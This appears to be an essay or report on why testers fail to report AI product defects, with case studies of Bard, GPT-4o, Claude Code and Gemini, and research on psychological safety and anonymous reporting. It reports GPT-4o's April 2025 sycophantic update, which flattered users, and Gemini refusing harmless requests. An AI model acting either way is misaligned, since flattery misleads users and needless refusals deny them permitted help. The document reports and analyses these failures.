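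In March, two reviewers on Google's responsible innovation team also objected to Bard and recommended blocking its release, according to a New York Times report in Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. People familiar with the process told the Times that the team's director, Jen Gennai, removed this recommendation from the document and played down the risks. Gennai replied that the reviewers weren't supposed to say whether Google should proceed, because Bard was an experiment, and that she had corrected mistakes and added more risks. She told Bloomberg that she then sent the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch.

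According to Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025), Google later told Wired that no team with a role in approving or blocking a launch had recommended against it. This could be true even if both reviewers objected, if Google did not count them as having such a role. Dated drafts would show what the senior leaders read. Other records may contain little. A former employee told Fox News Digital that Google handled such reviews through an online form with no alerts and usually no deadlines, in a story reprinted in Mammoth Times as *How a ‘code red’ meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*.

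Bard's errors very likely belong in the overruled category. It is less certain who overruled the reviewers and whether senior leaders knew how strongly the reviewers felt.

Google had been told about Bard's errors before it launched, but its decision to launch can be defended. Its leaders knew that Bard made mistakes, so they limited access, added disclaimers and called it an experiment. Some employees thought that the company had checked it well enough and that it was safer than competing chatbots. About 80,000 people helped to test Bard, according to a Wired estimate reported by Android Authority. In a group that large, somebody will strongly dislike almost any product, so a reporter who looks for a damning quotation afterwards will find one. Some of the people who viewed the February note may also have disagreed with it.

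The episode is poor evidence of preference falsification, since the testers said what they thought in front of thousands of colleagues. But they mostly complained about accuracy, and such complaints reveal little about a person's politics. Employees who worked on ethics told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile, and several staff saw new rules for internal mailing lists as a way to police speech. One former employee said that asking to work on fairness had hurt their performance review. People willing to criticize Bard's accuracy might therefore have hesitated to criticize how it dealt with race.

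### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, OpenAI then tried these versions on some of its users. The clear winner was one that staff called HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it each day.

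Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said it felt off. It was too prone to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI began releasing it anyway on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

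OpenAI overruled its testers on this defect, and confidence in that finding is high because the company admitted it. It wrote that it had weighed the testers' impressions against the approval of users in the trial, and that launching was "the wrong call".

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some expert testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be right if the team used the channel outside formal testing. The employees might also have been describing earlier events with a word that became much more familiar after the scandal, although OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time. Someone at the company could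 probably settle this in a few minutes by checking when the channel was created and reading its first messages. Managers set aside a vague warning unless testers were complaining in the channel about HH's sycophancy before 24 April, in which case the warning was specific and concerned behaviour that the company's own Model Spec discouraged.

Neither OpenAI nor the Times described anyone who was afraid to criticize the model more strongly, and criticizing its tone was Model Behavior's job. Testers may still have softened their objection out of fear, since a nervous person might choose a phrase like "slightly off." Some of the newspaper's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, but talking to a reporter is much riskier than telling a colleague that a chatbot is too flattering.

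A simpler explanation is that the testers sensed a problem they couldn't name, and managers trusted the metrics more than the testers' impressions. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. If so, the defect was partly unseen, and a good test would have helped more than staff who were more willing to speak up.

Hindsight also affects how we read the earlier signs. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The emails now look like early reports of the same fault, but at the time they were puzzling, and they concerned an earlier version of the model.

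OpenAI withdrew HH and went back to GG, an update from late March. But Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included GG. GG therefore deserves its own post-mortem, because an investigator who looked only at HH, the update that caused the row, would miss the milder defect that OpenAI put back.

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5, a less flattering model, the default, and it has since changed how it approves launches. But commercial pressure continued. That October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

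### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In early 2026 many customers complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse, especially at coding. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some of the company's heaviest users were angry and that people online were speculating about its motives. Later in April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints about the company's coding tool to three separate changes.

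The most instructive of the three was a bug in how Claude Code handled Claude's earlier reasoning. The tool normally keeps that reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can refer back to why it made an edit. On 26 March Anthropic introduced a change to save money and time when a customer returned to a session after more than an hour away. The program was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, but it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices. Engineers and automated tools had reviewed the code, it had passed several kinds of test, and staff had been using the product in their own work. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

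Some of those staff were not using the same version of the product as customers. Anthropic promised that more of them would use "the exact public build" instead of the version for testing new features. An experiment that ran only on its internal servers also made the bug harder to reproduce. But giving everyone the public build might not have exposed the bug, because an unrelated change to how the program displayed Claude's reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore missed it even when they tested the public build.

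Staff therefore probably didn't notice the bug (medium confidence). Reporting that a coding tool forgets things doesn't reveal anyone's politics, and Anthropic gave specific technical reasons why its staff would have missed the fault. But that explanation comes only from the company. An employee may have noticed Claude losing track of a task and blamed bad luck, or assumed that someone else had reported it.

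On 16 April, Anthropic made another change, instructing Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. It had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no drop in the scores it was watching. It later ran a wider set of tests, found a 3 per cent fall on one of them, and removed the instruction on 20 April. This defect was probably unseen too, again with medium confidence, because few people could detect a 3 per cent difference from ordinary use.

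The remaining change does not fit any of the three labels. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude's default reasoning effort because at the higher setting Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to freeze. Anthropic knew from internal tests that the lower setting made Claude slightly less intelligent and much faster, and it accepted that trade-off. It explained the change in a message inside the product and reversed it on 7 April after customers objected. "Overruled" would be the right label only if an employee had argued against the change, and Anthropic did not mention anyone who had.

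Customers who suspected Anthropic of weakening Claude on purpose had some grounds, since the company had lowered a setting that affected quality. But it had announced that change, and it denied ever degrading its models intentionally. The three changes affected different customers on different dates, so together they looked like one broad decline, which made them look like a deliberate policy. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the normal variation in feedback.

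AI reviewers may now catch some of what staff miss. When Anthropic later asked its models to review the faulty code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the memory bug if it had access to all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 missed it. The company also promised slower, more gradual releases for changes that might make Claude less intelligent.

### Gemini's image generator, February 2024

Google added the ability to draw people to its Gemini chatbot, formerly Bard, at the start of February 2024 and switched it off about three weeks later. Users who asked for pictures of popes, medieval knights, America's Founding Fathers or Nazis had been getting people of colour. Testers would have had good reason to keep quiet about this defect, so it is the easiest of the four to blame on preference falsification.

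In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that someone who asked for a football player would not always get the same ethnicity. But it had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan did not say whether any employee had seen the problem before the launch. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin came closer to answering that question when he said the mistake was "mostly due to not thorough testing", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*.

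Testers may have missed the defect for a technical reason. Gemini rewrote a user's request before passing it to the model that drew the picture, so "an auto mechanic" might become an Asian auto mechanic in one image and a Native American one in another. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* describes a test in which ImageFX, a Google tool that used the same drawing model without the rewriting step, produced historically accurate pictures. Employees who tested only the drawing model would therefore not have seen the defect. A former employee told Wired that staff who tried an uncensored version before release had complained about the opposite fault, because the word "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people.

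Two articles blamed Google's culture. Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, on the news site Pirate Wires, reported that almost every employee he spoke with had used the phrase "culture of fear". One engineer had listed his pronouns against his wishes because he feared retribution. A product manager said, "I'm right leaning myself, but I've got a career." Block and Reingold's *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (2024), in The Free Press, drew on interviews with former employees, one of whom recalled policing his own actions and language every day. It also gave two facts that do not depend on anyone's memory. Google fired the engineer James Damore in 2017 after he criticized its diversity policies in a memo, and 88 per cent of its employees' political donations in 2020 went to Democrats. Both make it plausible that a complaint about too much diversity would have met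 the one-sided suspicion in Morris's model.

These witnesses volunteered, and people who volunteer to talk to a publication hostile to Google's diversity policies probably dislike those policies more than the average employee does. Google had over 150,000 staff, so even a hundred interviews would have covered fewer than one in a thousand. Of the former employees whom Block and Reingold named, Shaun Maguire left Google's investment arm in 2019 and David Kiferbaum left Google in 2023, so neither was there when the feature launched. The investment arm also called Maguire's claims about its hiring baseless. Interviews like these can show that some people were afraid, and of what, and can help an investigator decide whom to ask next. But they can't establish how common the fear was, or that anyone who tested the image generator saw a Black Nazi and decided not to mention it. No tester seems to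 have said publicly that they did this.

Solana's most important claim, which he attributes to people close to the project, is that somebody warned the Gemini team about "overdiversification" before the launch. If so, at least one person was willing to speak up, and the team went ahead anyway. But he did not publish the warning, date it or say who gave it, and no such document appears to have become public since. The former employees who spoke to Wired described a different warning. They said testers had urged the product team to block all pictures of people, because they feared that the model would depict some of them insensitively. Following that advice would have prevented the scandal, but this does not show that the testers predicted it.

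The best label for this case is "overruled", because people reportedly close to the project described a warning. Confidence in that label is low, and "unseen" is nearly as likely.

There is still a serious argument that staff noticed the defect and didn't report it. Ordinary requests set it off, many people worked on the product, and they had seen what happened to Damore. That nobody has admitted to keeping quiet is only weak evidence against this. But the same argument would fit almost any defect at any company whose staff seem to share a political outlook. The newsletter Stratechery, for example, detected "abject timidity" in Gemini's answers, but the answers would have been the same if nobody had tried the right prompts, or if an employee had complained and a manager had ignored her.

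Similar faults appeared at OpenAI, which has a different culture. *Google's AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, drew five white men when asked for a group of surgeons, despite rules requiring equal representation, and refused to draw a beautiful white model. Albergotti concluded that companies find it extremely hard to control such systems precisely. TheWrap's *Inside the Crisis at Google* objects that stories about a culture war overstate how organized Google is. Solana partly agreed, since his sources described teams that rarely worked together and offers of help that got lost. In such a company, a warning could have disappeared even if no one was afraid to give it and no one decided to reject it.

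Google has recovered commercially. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that, according to Google, Gemini's regular users had more than doubled in a year to 900 million. We can't tell from that growth whether a tester there would now find it easier to raise a similar problem. Google could still investigate what went wrong in 2024 by searching the complete chatbot's logs from the weeks before launch, if it still has them, for requests involving popes, knights and Nazis. If staff made such requests and received the wrong pictures, an investigator would know whom to interview.

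## Building teams that report failures

A company needs teams that report defects during testing, because it is too late to learn after a bad release that testers kept one to themselves. Most research on what makes teams do this concerns psychological safety, and it grew out of a hospital study whose result surprised its author.

### Hospital units that recorded more errors

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson joined Harvard researchers who were counting medication errors. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. Edmondson also sent a survey about leadership and teamwork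 to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 returned it.

She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but they had more. Error rates correlated at 0.74 with how highly staff rated their nurse manager's coaching, and at 0.76 with how well they thought their unit performed. (A correlation of 1 here means that two rankings of the units match exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.)

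Edmondson thought the more likely explanation was that nurses who weren't afraid of their manager disclosed more of their mistakes, rather than that easygoing managers let standards slip and their nurses made more. She had some evidence for this. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about only because someone had volunteered them, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that also showed up in the charts. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error, which staff had little reason to hide, showed no such pattern. A second researcher, who knew neither the error counts nor the survey answers, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and this ranking matched the error rates with one unit out of place.

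The interviews also pointed to fear. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes a nurse from a punitive unit who said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." Managers in the stricter units tended to wear business suits, while those in the open units often wore scrubs and talked to staff about their own mistakes.

Eight units is a very small sample, though. Edmondson's most direct measure of willingness to report correlated with error rates at 0.55, which was not statistically significant. She also conceded that she could not separate the errors staff made from the errors anyone detected.

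A company testing a model can partly avoid that problem by giving two teams the same model for the same week. If one team files forty reports and the other files four, the difference must come from what the testers tried, noticed and chose to mention, because the model's faults are the same. A manager who praises the second team for finding few faults may be rewarding them for not reporting failures.

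Units in the same hospital differed widely. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that such differences exist at the level of small groups, typically of four to 20 people, and have a lot to do with particular doctors and nurse managers. The habits of the person who runs a tester's sessions may therefore help her more than a chief executive's speech about openness.

### Seven survey items and 51 teams

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, took the idea to an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. She asked members of each team how accurately seven statements described it, on a scale from 1 to 7. In paraphrase, the statements were:

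1. Teammates often hold a mistake against the person who made it.
2. Members can raise problems and difficult issues.
3. People here sometimes reject others for being different.
4. Taking a risk on this team is safe.
5. Asking teammates for help is difficult.
6. Nobody here would deliberately undermine my efforts.
7. Teammates value and use my particular skills.

Agreeing with the first, third or fifth statement lowers the score. A team's score is the average of its members' scores. Averaging makes sense only if teammates broadly agree, and they did agree with one another much more than with people in other teams.

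Edmondson received answers from 427 people in 51 teams. She also asked them about "learning behaviour", which includes seeking feedback, discussing errors and questioning assumptions. Outside managers who received each team's work rated the team separately. Psychological safety correlated with learning behaviour at 0.80 when team members rated both, and at 0.60 when the outside managers rated the learning. It correlated with the managers' ratings of team performance at 0.47. Once she accounted for safety, members' confidence that their team could do its job added little to predictions of learning behaviour, at least when members rated their own learning.

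Members of one product team with a low score kept developing the solution they thought management wanted, and one said that colleagues worried about "getting their hands slapped" if they questioned the assignment. Testers who hear that a model will launch on Tuesday whatever happens could easily behave the same way.

These findings all came from one company, and Edmondson surveyed each team only once. A team may discuss its errors because members feel safe, or members may feel safe because they have discussed errors before and nothing bad happened. She thought each probably strengthened the other.

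### What larger bodies of evidence add

By 2017, researchers had enough studies to pool in a meta-analysis. The figures below are average correlations with psychological safety, adjusted for imprecise measurement.

| Compared with psychological safety | Individuals | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Sharing information | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Task performance | 0.43 | 0.29 |
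| Speaking up with ideas or concerns | 0.31 | – |
| Support from peers | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Knowing what one's role is | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Good relations with the leader | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Of the outcomes in the table, speaking up is the closest to a tester's decision to report a failure, and its correlation with psychological safety is among the lowest. The correlation is 0.31, based on eight samples with 4,758 people in total. This means that psychological safety is associated with about a tenth of the variation in how much people speak up.

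Even these figures may be too high. Only 13 per cent of the correlations compared ratings from different people. In the rest, the same person usually described both the team and the outcome, so a cheerful employee could have rated everything highly. For individuals, the correlation with task performance was 0.40 when someone judged the performance and 0.07 when researchers used an objective measure, such as a course result. *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety* covered 217 studies, all of which relied on self-reports rather than observed behaviour. The hospital study is unusual because investigators counted errors. A high survey score is a reason to expect more bug reports from a team, but a company should still check whether the team files them.

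### A trial with a thousand managers

Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022) tested whether managers can make their teams psychologically safer, which these correlations don't show. Their paper, *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, reports a six-week randomised trial in late 2021 at Sandoz, then a division of the drug company Novartis. The trial involved about 1,000 teams and more than 7,000 employees in over 65 countries.

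The company randomly assigned each team's manager to one of three groups. It emailed managers in two of the groups, asking them to meet one-to-one with each team member every week, and sent them a page of advice and two reminders. The advice for the "needs" group was to move the conversation away from daily work. A manager might ask an employee to bring a topic that mattered to her, such as her career or a relationship within the team, and work on it with her over the six weeks. The advice for the "tasks" group was to find out what was keeping each person from doing their best work and remove it. The company told the third group only that it was studying meeting habits.

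Castro and colleagues measured psychological safety with two questions from the company's regular survey, on whether the team valued different perspectives and whether the employee felt safe sharing feedback with colleagues. Their main analysis covered 508 teams. The needs advice raised the average score by 1.82 points from about 83 on a 100-point scale, a gain of 2.2 per cent, or 0.16 standard deviations. The tasks advice raised it by 0.83 points, which was not statistically significant.

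Teams that started in the lowest third gained 4.36 points from the needs advice, while the tasks advice did little for them. Teams in the middle third gained from both, and slightly more from the tasks advice. Teams in the highest third didn't improve, perhaps because they were already scoring above 90. In a 2025 revision, Castro and colleagues added that the interventions worked particularly well for junior leaders and majority-male teams.

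This is a respectable result for a few emails. Many managers may have ignored the advice, in which case following it has a larger effect than the trial measured. But a company that copies the trial should expect a small improvement. *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams' Psychological Safety*, an MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article by people who ran the trial at Sandoz, gives gains of 12 and 6 per cent, which don't match the 2.2 and 1 per cent in the paper.

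Neither kind of advice changed employees' answers when the company asked them, in a survey about the organisation as a whole, whether they felt free to speak their minds without fear of negative consequences. Employees may have grown more comfortable with their managers but still feared what would happen if their opinions travelled further. This is worrying for anyone hoping to hear about awkward defects, because a complaint that could delay a launch would certainly travel further. Castro and colleagues also measured how people felt, not how many problems they reported.

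In *Encouraging employees to submit ideas*, Klein (2025) registered a field experiment scheduled for June 2025 at a medium-sized German company. She planned to test whether reassuring wording leads employees to submit more ideas through an online form. The registration contains no results, but a company could run the same experiment on its own bug-report form in a week or two.

### Fear and futility

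Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85 per cent recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The concerns included a colleague's or boss's competence, badly organised work, pay, and disagreement with company policy. Many had worried about looking like a troublemaker or damaging a relationship, and others had thought that nothing would change.

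In 2011 James Detert and Edmondson described several beliefs that lead people to censor themselves at work without checking whether the beliefs are true. Employees may believe that criticising a project will offend the boss who created it, that they need solid data or a solution before speaking, that they shouldn't go over their boss's head or embarrass him in front of others, and that raising problems will harm their careers. People bring these beliefs, which are sometimes correct, from earlier jobs and perhaps from school.

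Fear and the belief that reporting is pointless both stop testers from filing reports. In the earlier inequality for a tester's choice, *p × V + E > C*, fear raises *C*, the harm to her reputation, and futility lowers *p*, the chance that her report will make a difference. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) found that fear and futility affect people in different ways. It pooled 162 papers on "voice", meaning how much employees speak up, and "silence", how much they deliberately withhold.

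People who spoke up more withheld only slightly less, with a correlation of just −0.15 between voice and silence. A person either raises a particular concern or doesn't, but over a month she may raise many and withhold several others. A tester who files thirty crash reports can still be hiding what she noticed about the model's answers on abortion.

Voice depended mostly on whether people thought they could have an effect. This belief accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in voice that the statistical model explained, and psychological safety for 28 per cent. For silence, the belief accounted for 11 per cent and psychological safety for 85 per cent. Sherf and colleagues found a similar pattern in a six-month study of employees. *When Is Silence Golden*, a meta-analysis with 63,134 employees, also found that psychological safety accounted for a large share of the explained variation in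 silence, while beliefs and conditions that encourage initiative, such as autonomy, mattered more for voice.

If a team has stopped reporting because nothing ever happens, the company should act on some reports and tell the team what it did. The Google employees who told Bloomberg that raising ethical concerns had become futile, for example, might have needed evidence that someone could still stop a launch, rather than reassurance. If testers are afraid, visible fixes won't be enough, and they need protection from retaliation or a way to report anonymously. A lead can start to tell which problem a team has by asking each tester privately what she thinks would happen if she filed an awkward report. "Nothing" suggests she thinks reporting is futile, and "people would talk" suggests she is afraid.

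Sherf and colleagues found that burnout was much more closely related to silence than to speaking up, and *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice (2025)*, a later meta-analysis, reached the same conclusion. Withholding concerns may wear people out, or worn-out people may stop raising them. Either way, a lead shouldn't treat a team's silence in the exhausting last week before a launch as strong evidence that nothing is wrong.

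### What a test lead can do

The advice here is inferred from studies of nurses, furniture makers and pharmaceutical staff, none of whom were testing AI models. Most of it costs very little to follow.

Before a session, the lead should meet each tester alone for 15 minutes and ask what would make a finding hard to report. She should tell the whole team who will read the notes, who will decide what to do about them, and by when. She can contradict the beliefs that Detert and Edmondson described by saying that a report needs no solution, that one odd answer is enough to report, and that she wants to hear about faults in the parts of the model she worked on herself. If the company has a written standard for the model's behaviour, she should give testers the sentences on political fairness so they can cite them.

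During the session, testers should write down what they saw before anyone discusses it. The most junior person should then speak first, because a contractor who has just heard a director praise the model is unlikely to call it slanted. *Making It Safe*, a survey of 23 neonatal intensive care units, found that staff in higher-status professions tended to feel more psychologically safe. Psychological safety was also higher in units whose leaders invited and appreciated others' contributions.

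The lead should contribute an awkward finding of her own, preferably one she is unsure about. She might say, "I asked for jokes about both party leaders and got only one. I can't tell whether that's a fault or bad luck." Like the nurse managers who discussed their mistakes, she shows that a person can say this and keep her job. She shouldn't ask the group whether anybody has political concerns, because whoever answers will stand out. She should also postpone arguments about whether a behaviour is a fault, since a tester who has to defend her report in front of eight people may not bring another.

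Every report should get an answer within a few days, even if the company rejects it. The answer should show the tester that someone took her seriously, for example by saying "We ran your prompt 200 times and the refusals were evenly split" rather than "Thanks for flagging!" The lead should also watch what happens to people who filed unpopular reports. If a colleague starts joking about their politics in the team chat, the lead has to stop it that day, because everyone else in the channel is learning how risky it is to file a report.

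### The first reply to an unwelcome report

A tester tells her manager that the model refuses to joke about one party's leader. He asks, "Why were you testing that?" He may only want to reproduce the fault, but she is likely to take the question as an accusation.

In the earlier example, the tester spoke up because she expected a benefit of 7 and a harm of 5. If her manager's question leads her to expect a harm of 8 next time, she will keep quiet. She will also keep quiet if he thanks her warmly but does nothing, and she then sees only a one-in-ten chance of a fix.

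A better reply would be "Can you show me the prompt? I'll run it with the parties swapped and tell you on Thursday what I found." With this reply, he treats the report as a question about the model and tells her when to expect an answer. He hasn't agreed that the model is biased, and he may well conclude on Thursday that it isn't.

Research supports the general point, if not these numbers. *The Bridge Connecting Science and Practice*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, links hostility from supervisors to less speaking up afterwards. Edmondson proposed in 1996 that a nurse manager's behaviour creates a climate of openness or fear that then sustains itself. In the six-month study by Sherf and colleagues, however, people who spoke up more did not later feel safer or more influential. Speaking up may do little by itself to build confidence, so a manager can't assume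 that testers will get used to it no matter what reply they get.

### Routine work and too much comfort

Some researchers think that a team can have too much psychological safety. Liat Eldor, Michal Hodor and Peter Cappelli reported in 2023 that very high levels were associated with worse performance on routine tasks, but less so where employees held one another accountable. Edmondson had acknowledged in 1999 that discussing and experimenting take time and could make a team less efficient at repetitive work that needs little improvement. Matthew Pearsall and Aleksander Ellis found in 2011 that teams whose members judged actions mainly by their results were more likely to cheat when psychological safety was high.

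Model testing includes both exploratory work and set procedures. Someone who spends an afternoon talking to a model to see what seems wrong needs freedom to follow a hunch and be mistaken. Someone who has to run 500 prepared prompts and record every answer needs to finish the list, and her lead should be annoyed if she skips the last hundred and makes up the results. Edmondson never meant psychological safety to excuse that. A lead can insist that people complete the tests without holding the findings against them.

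### Teams that forgive mistakes but not opinions

Most of this evidence concerns errors at work. A nurse who admits to hanging the wrong bag of medicine may look careless, but her colleagues learn nothing about her politics. A tester who complains that a model is unfair to conservatives hasn't made a mistake, but she faces the risk that Loury and Morris described, in which colleagues infer her values from her complaint. They can draw that inference even on a team that is very kind about mistakes.

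Of Edmondson's seven statements, only the one about rejecting people for being different comes close to measuring this risk, and a team's average can hide it. Suppose nine members of a ten-person team share the same politics and average 6.5, while the tenth has learned to keep her opinions to herself and scores 2. The team still averages 6.05, well above the furniture company's 5.25, yet the tenth member may be the most likely to notice that the model flatters the other nine. Friendliness can even make the problem worse. Edmondson distinguished psychological safety from cohesiveness because members of close-knit groups can become less willing to disagree.

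How safe people feel speaking up also seems to depend on the subject, since the audience in Braghieri's experiment affected students' answers on sensitive topics but hardly affected those on dull ones. A single question about whether they feel safe would have missed this difference.

A lead who wants to understand her own team should therefore ask testers about particular reports, such as how colleagues would react to someone who reported that the model freezes, that it lectures users who oppose abortion, or that it lectures users who support it. Testers need a way to answer without being identified, and the lead should look at the spread of answers as well as the average. If nearly everyone expects thanks for reporting the freeze but three people expect trouble for making one of the abortion reports, she probably won't receive that kind of complaint.

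## Asking questions that testers can answer without risk

Suppose a lead wants to know what her twelve testers privately think, so she sends them a form with no space for a name and sincerely promises that it is anonymous. One of them writes that the model lectures users about abortion in Polish but not in English. Only one person on the team speaks Polish, so anyone who reads the comment knows who wrote it, and the lead can't keep her promise.

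### How colleagues recognise an anonymous author

Colleagues can recognise who wrote a comment by its style, for example if one tester never uses capital letters or another calls every fault "a bit concerning". A tester's role can also help reveal who she is if only the contractors received the medical prompts, and so can timing if a comment arrives at 11 pm, when only one person was online. Colleagues can also combine weak clues to narrow down who wrote a comment. If six of the twelve testers are engineers and four of those were on leave on Thursday, a comment submitted that day about code has two possible authors.

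In model testing, the evidence in a report is often what most easily identifies the tester. If the company logs its employees' prompts, anyone with access to the logs can search for a quoted prompt and find the account that sent it. A tester who wants to stay anonymous should therefore describe the kind of prompt she used instead of pasting it. The person collecting the reports can then write a new example, run it from their own account and give that to the engineers.

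Language models have made it easier to guess who wrote something. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave a model the title and abstract of a scientific paper and the names of five possible authors. The model ranked the right author first 42 per cent of the time. Researchers given the same task did so 11 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. When the wrong candidates came from unrelated fields, the model could cut the list to about two names and still include the right one 84 per cent of the time, compared with 51 to 62 per cent when all five worked on similar problems. A team whose testers each cover a different subject is more like the case with unrelated fields, although a two-line comment contains far fewer clues than an abstract.

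Details that only one person knows are even more revealing. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, studied interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some details. Li used a language model with web search to match six of the 24 interviews that mentioned a publication to the specific work, for less than 50 cents per attempt. In several cases, the interviewer's follow-up questions had drawn out the identifying details. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts.

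Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, did something similar with 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. Even after the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, their software correctly identified 226 of the users. People who publish such links are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide. But identification also gets easier with fewer candidates, and a test team has very few.

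A tester can disguise her style by asking a language model to rewrite her comment. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) found that guided rewriting made it harder to identify who wrote a news article. Using the company's own chatbot could still expose her if it logs her draft under her name, and rewriting won't hide identifying details such as the fact that she speaks Polish.

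The company's response can also expose the tester. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) argues that a reporting system must hide people's names and also protect them from what others can infer from the resulting investigations. If the lead orders new tests in Polish the morning after the Polish speaker was seen filling in a form, the team will guess that her answers prompted them. The lead could instead review all the answers on a fixed date and order tests in several languages at once.

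### Named, confidential and anonymous answers

In a field experiment published in 1994, the management researcher David Antonioni had some employees rate their managers anonymously and others sign their ratings. Those who signed gave higher ratings. Managers were happier with signed feedback, while employees preferred anonymity.

The anonymous ratings weren't necessarily more accurate, because people who don't have to sign can also be careless or settle a score. In *Subordinate Ratings of Supervisor Performance*, Doyle distinguishes accountability that leads people to appease the boss from accountability that leads them to be accurate. A tester who signs a report may soften it to please the people who trained the model, or she may check her transcript twice.

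Managers may also take anonymous criticism less seriously. *The Effect of Anonymity in Upward Performance Evaluations* found that when negative feedback was voluntary, managers changed their behaviour less if it was anonymous than if it was signed. Requiring employees to give feedback reduced this problem. A test lead can likewise ask everyone to complete the form, which also prevents colleagues from treating a completed form as a sign of discontent.

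Confidential answers are often a good compromise, because the recipient can ask the tester for the prompt, check whether she used the right version of the model, and tell her what came of her answer. But the recipient may reveal the tester's name by accident or under pressure from a director. The tester is safer if the recipient works outside the team and has no say in anyone's promotion.

*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on why people give acceptable answers instead of true ones. It found only limited evidence on promises of anonymity. People seem readier to admit to drug use or tax evasion when promised anonymity, but emphasizing it too much may alert them to a danger they hadn't considered. Anonymity also doesn't help someone who is protecting her self-image, such as a tester who trained part of the model and doesn't want to believe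 it is unfair.

A lead with a small team should therefore promise less. She might say, "I may be able to guess who wrote some of these. I won't try to find out, and I won't pass on a name." For simple questions, she can use tick boxes instead of free text, which removes the clues in a tester's writing.

### Randomised response

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, a method that protects people by adding chance to their answers, so that even a named answer reveals little. In one common version, each tester privately rolls a die before answering a yes-or-no question. If she rolls 1 or 2, she says yes whatever she thinks. Otherwise, she tells the truth.

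Suppose 60 testers do this and 32 say the model is unfair. The die should have produced about 20 of the yeses. The other 12 came from the 40 or so people who answered truthfully, so the estimated share who think the model is unfair is 12 out of 40, or 30 per cent. If a manager learns that a particular tester said yes, the chance that that tester really thinks the model is unfair is only 56 per cent. *Connecting Randomized Response, Post-Randomization, Differential Privacy and t-Closeness via Deniability and Permutation* (2018) gives a formal measure of this protection, in which a person has more deniability when the possible true answers are closer to equally likely.

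The method's weakness is that nothing makes the tester follow the die. If she rolls a 1 but is afraid of being seen to complain, she can say no. If every nervous tester does this, only people who mean yes will say it, and their answers are no longer deniable. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2019) showed that, in theory, randomised response therefore does no better than a direct question when people fear retaliation.

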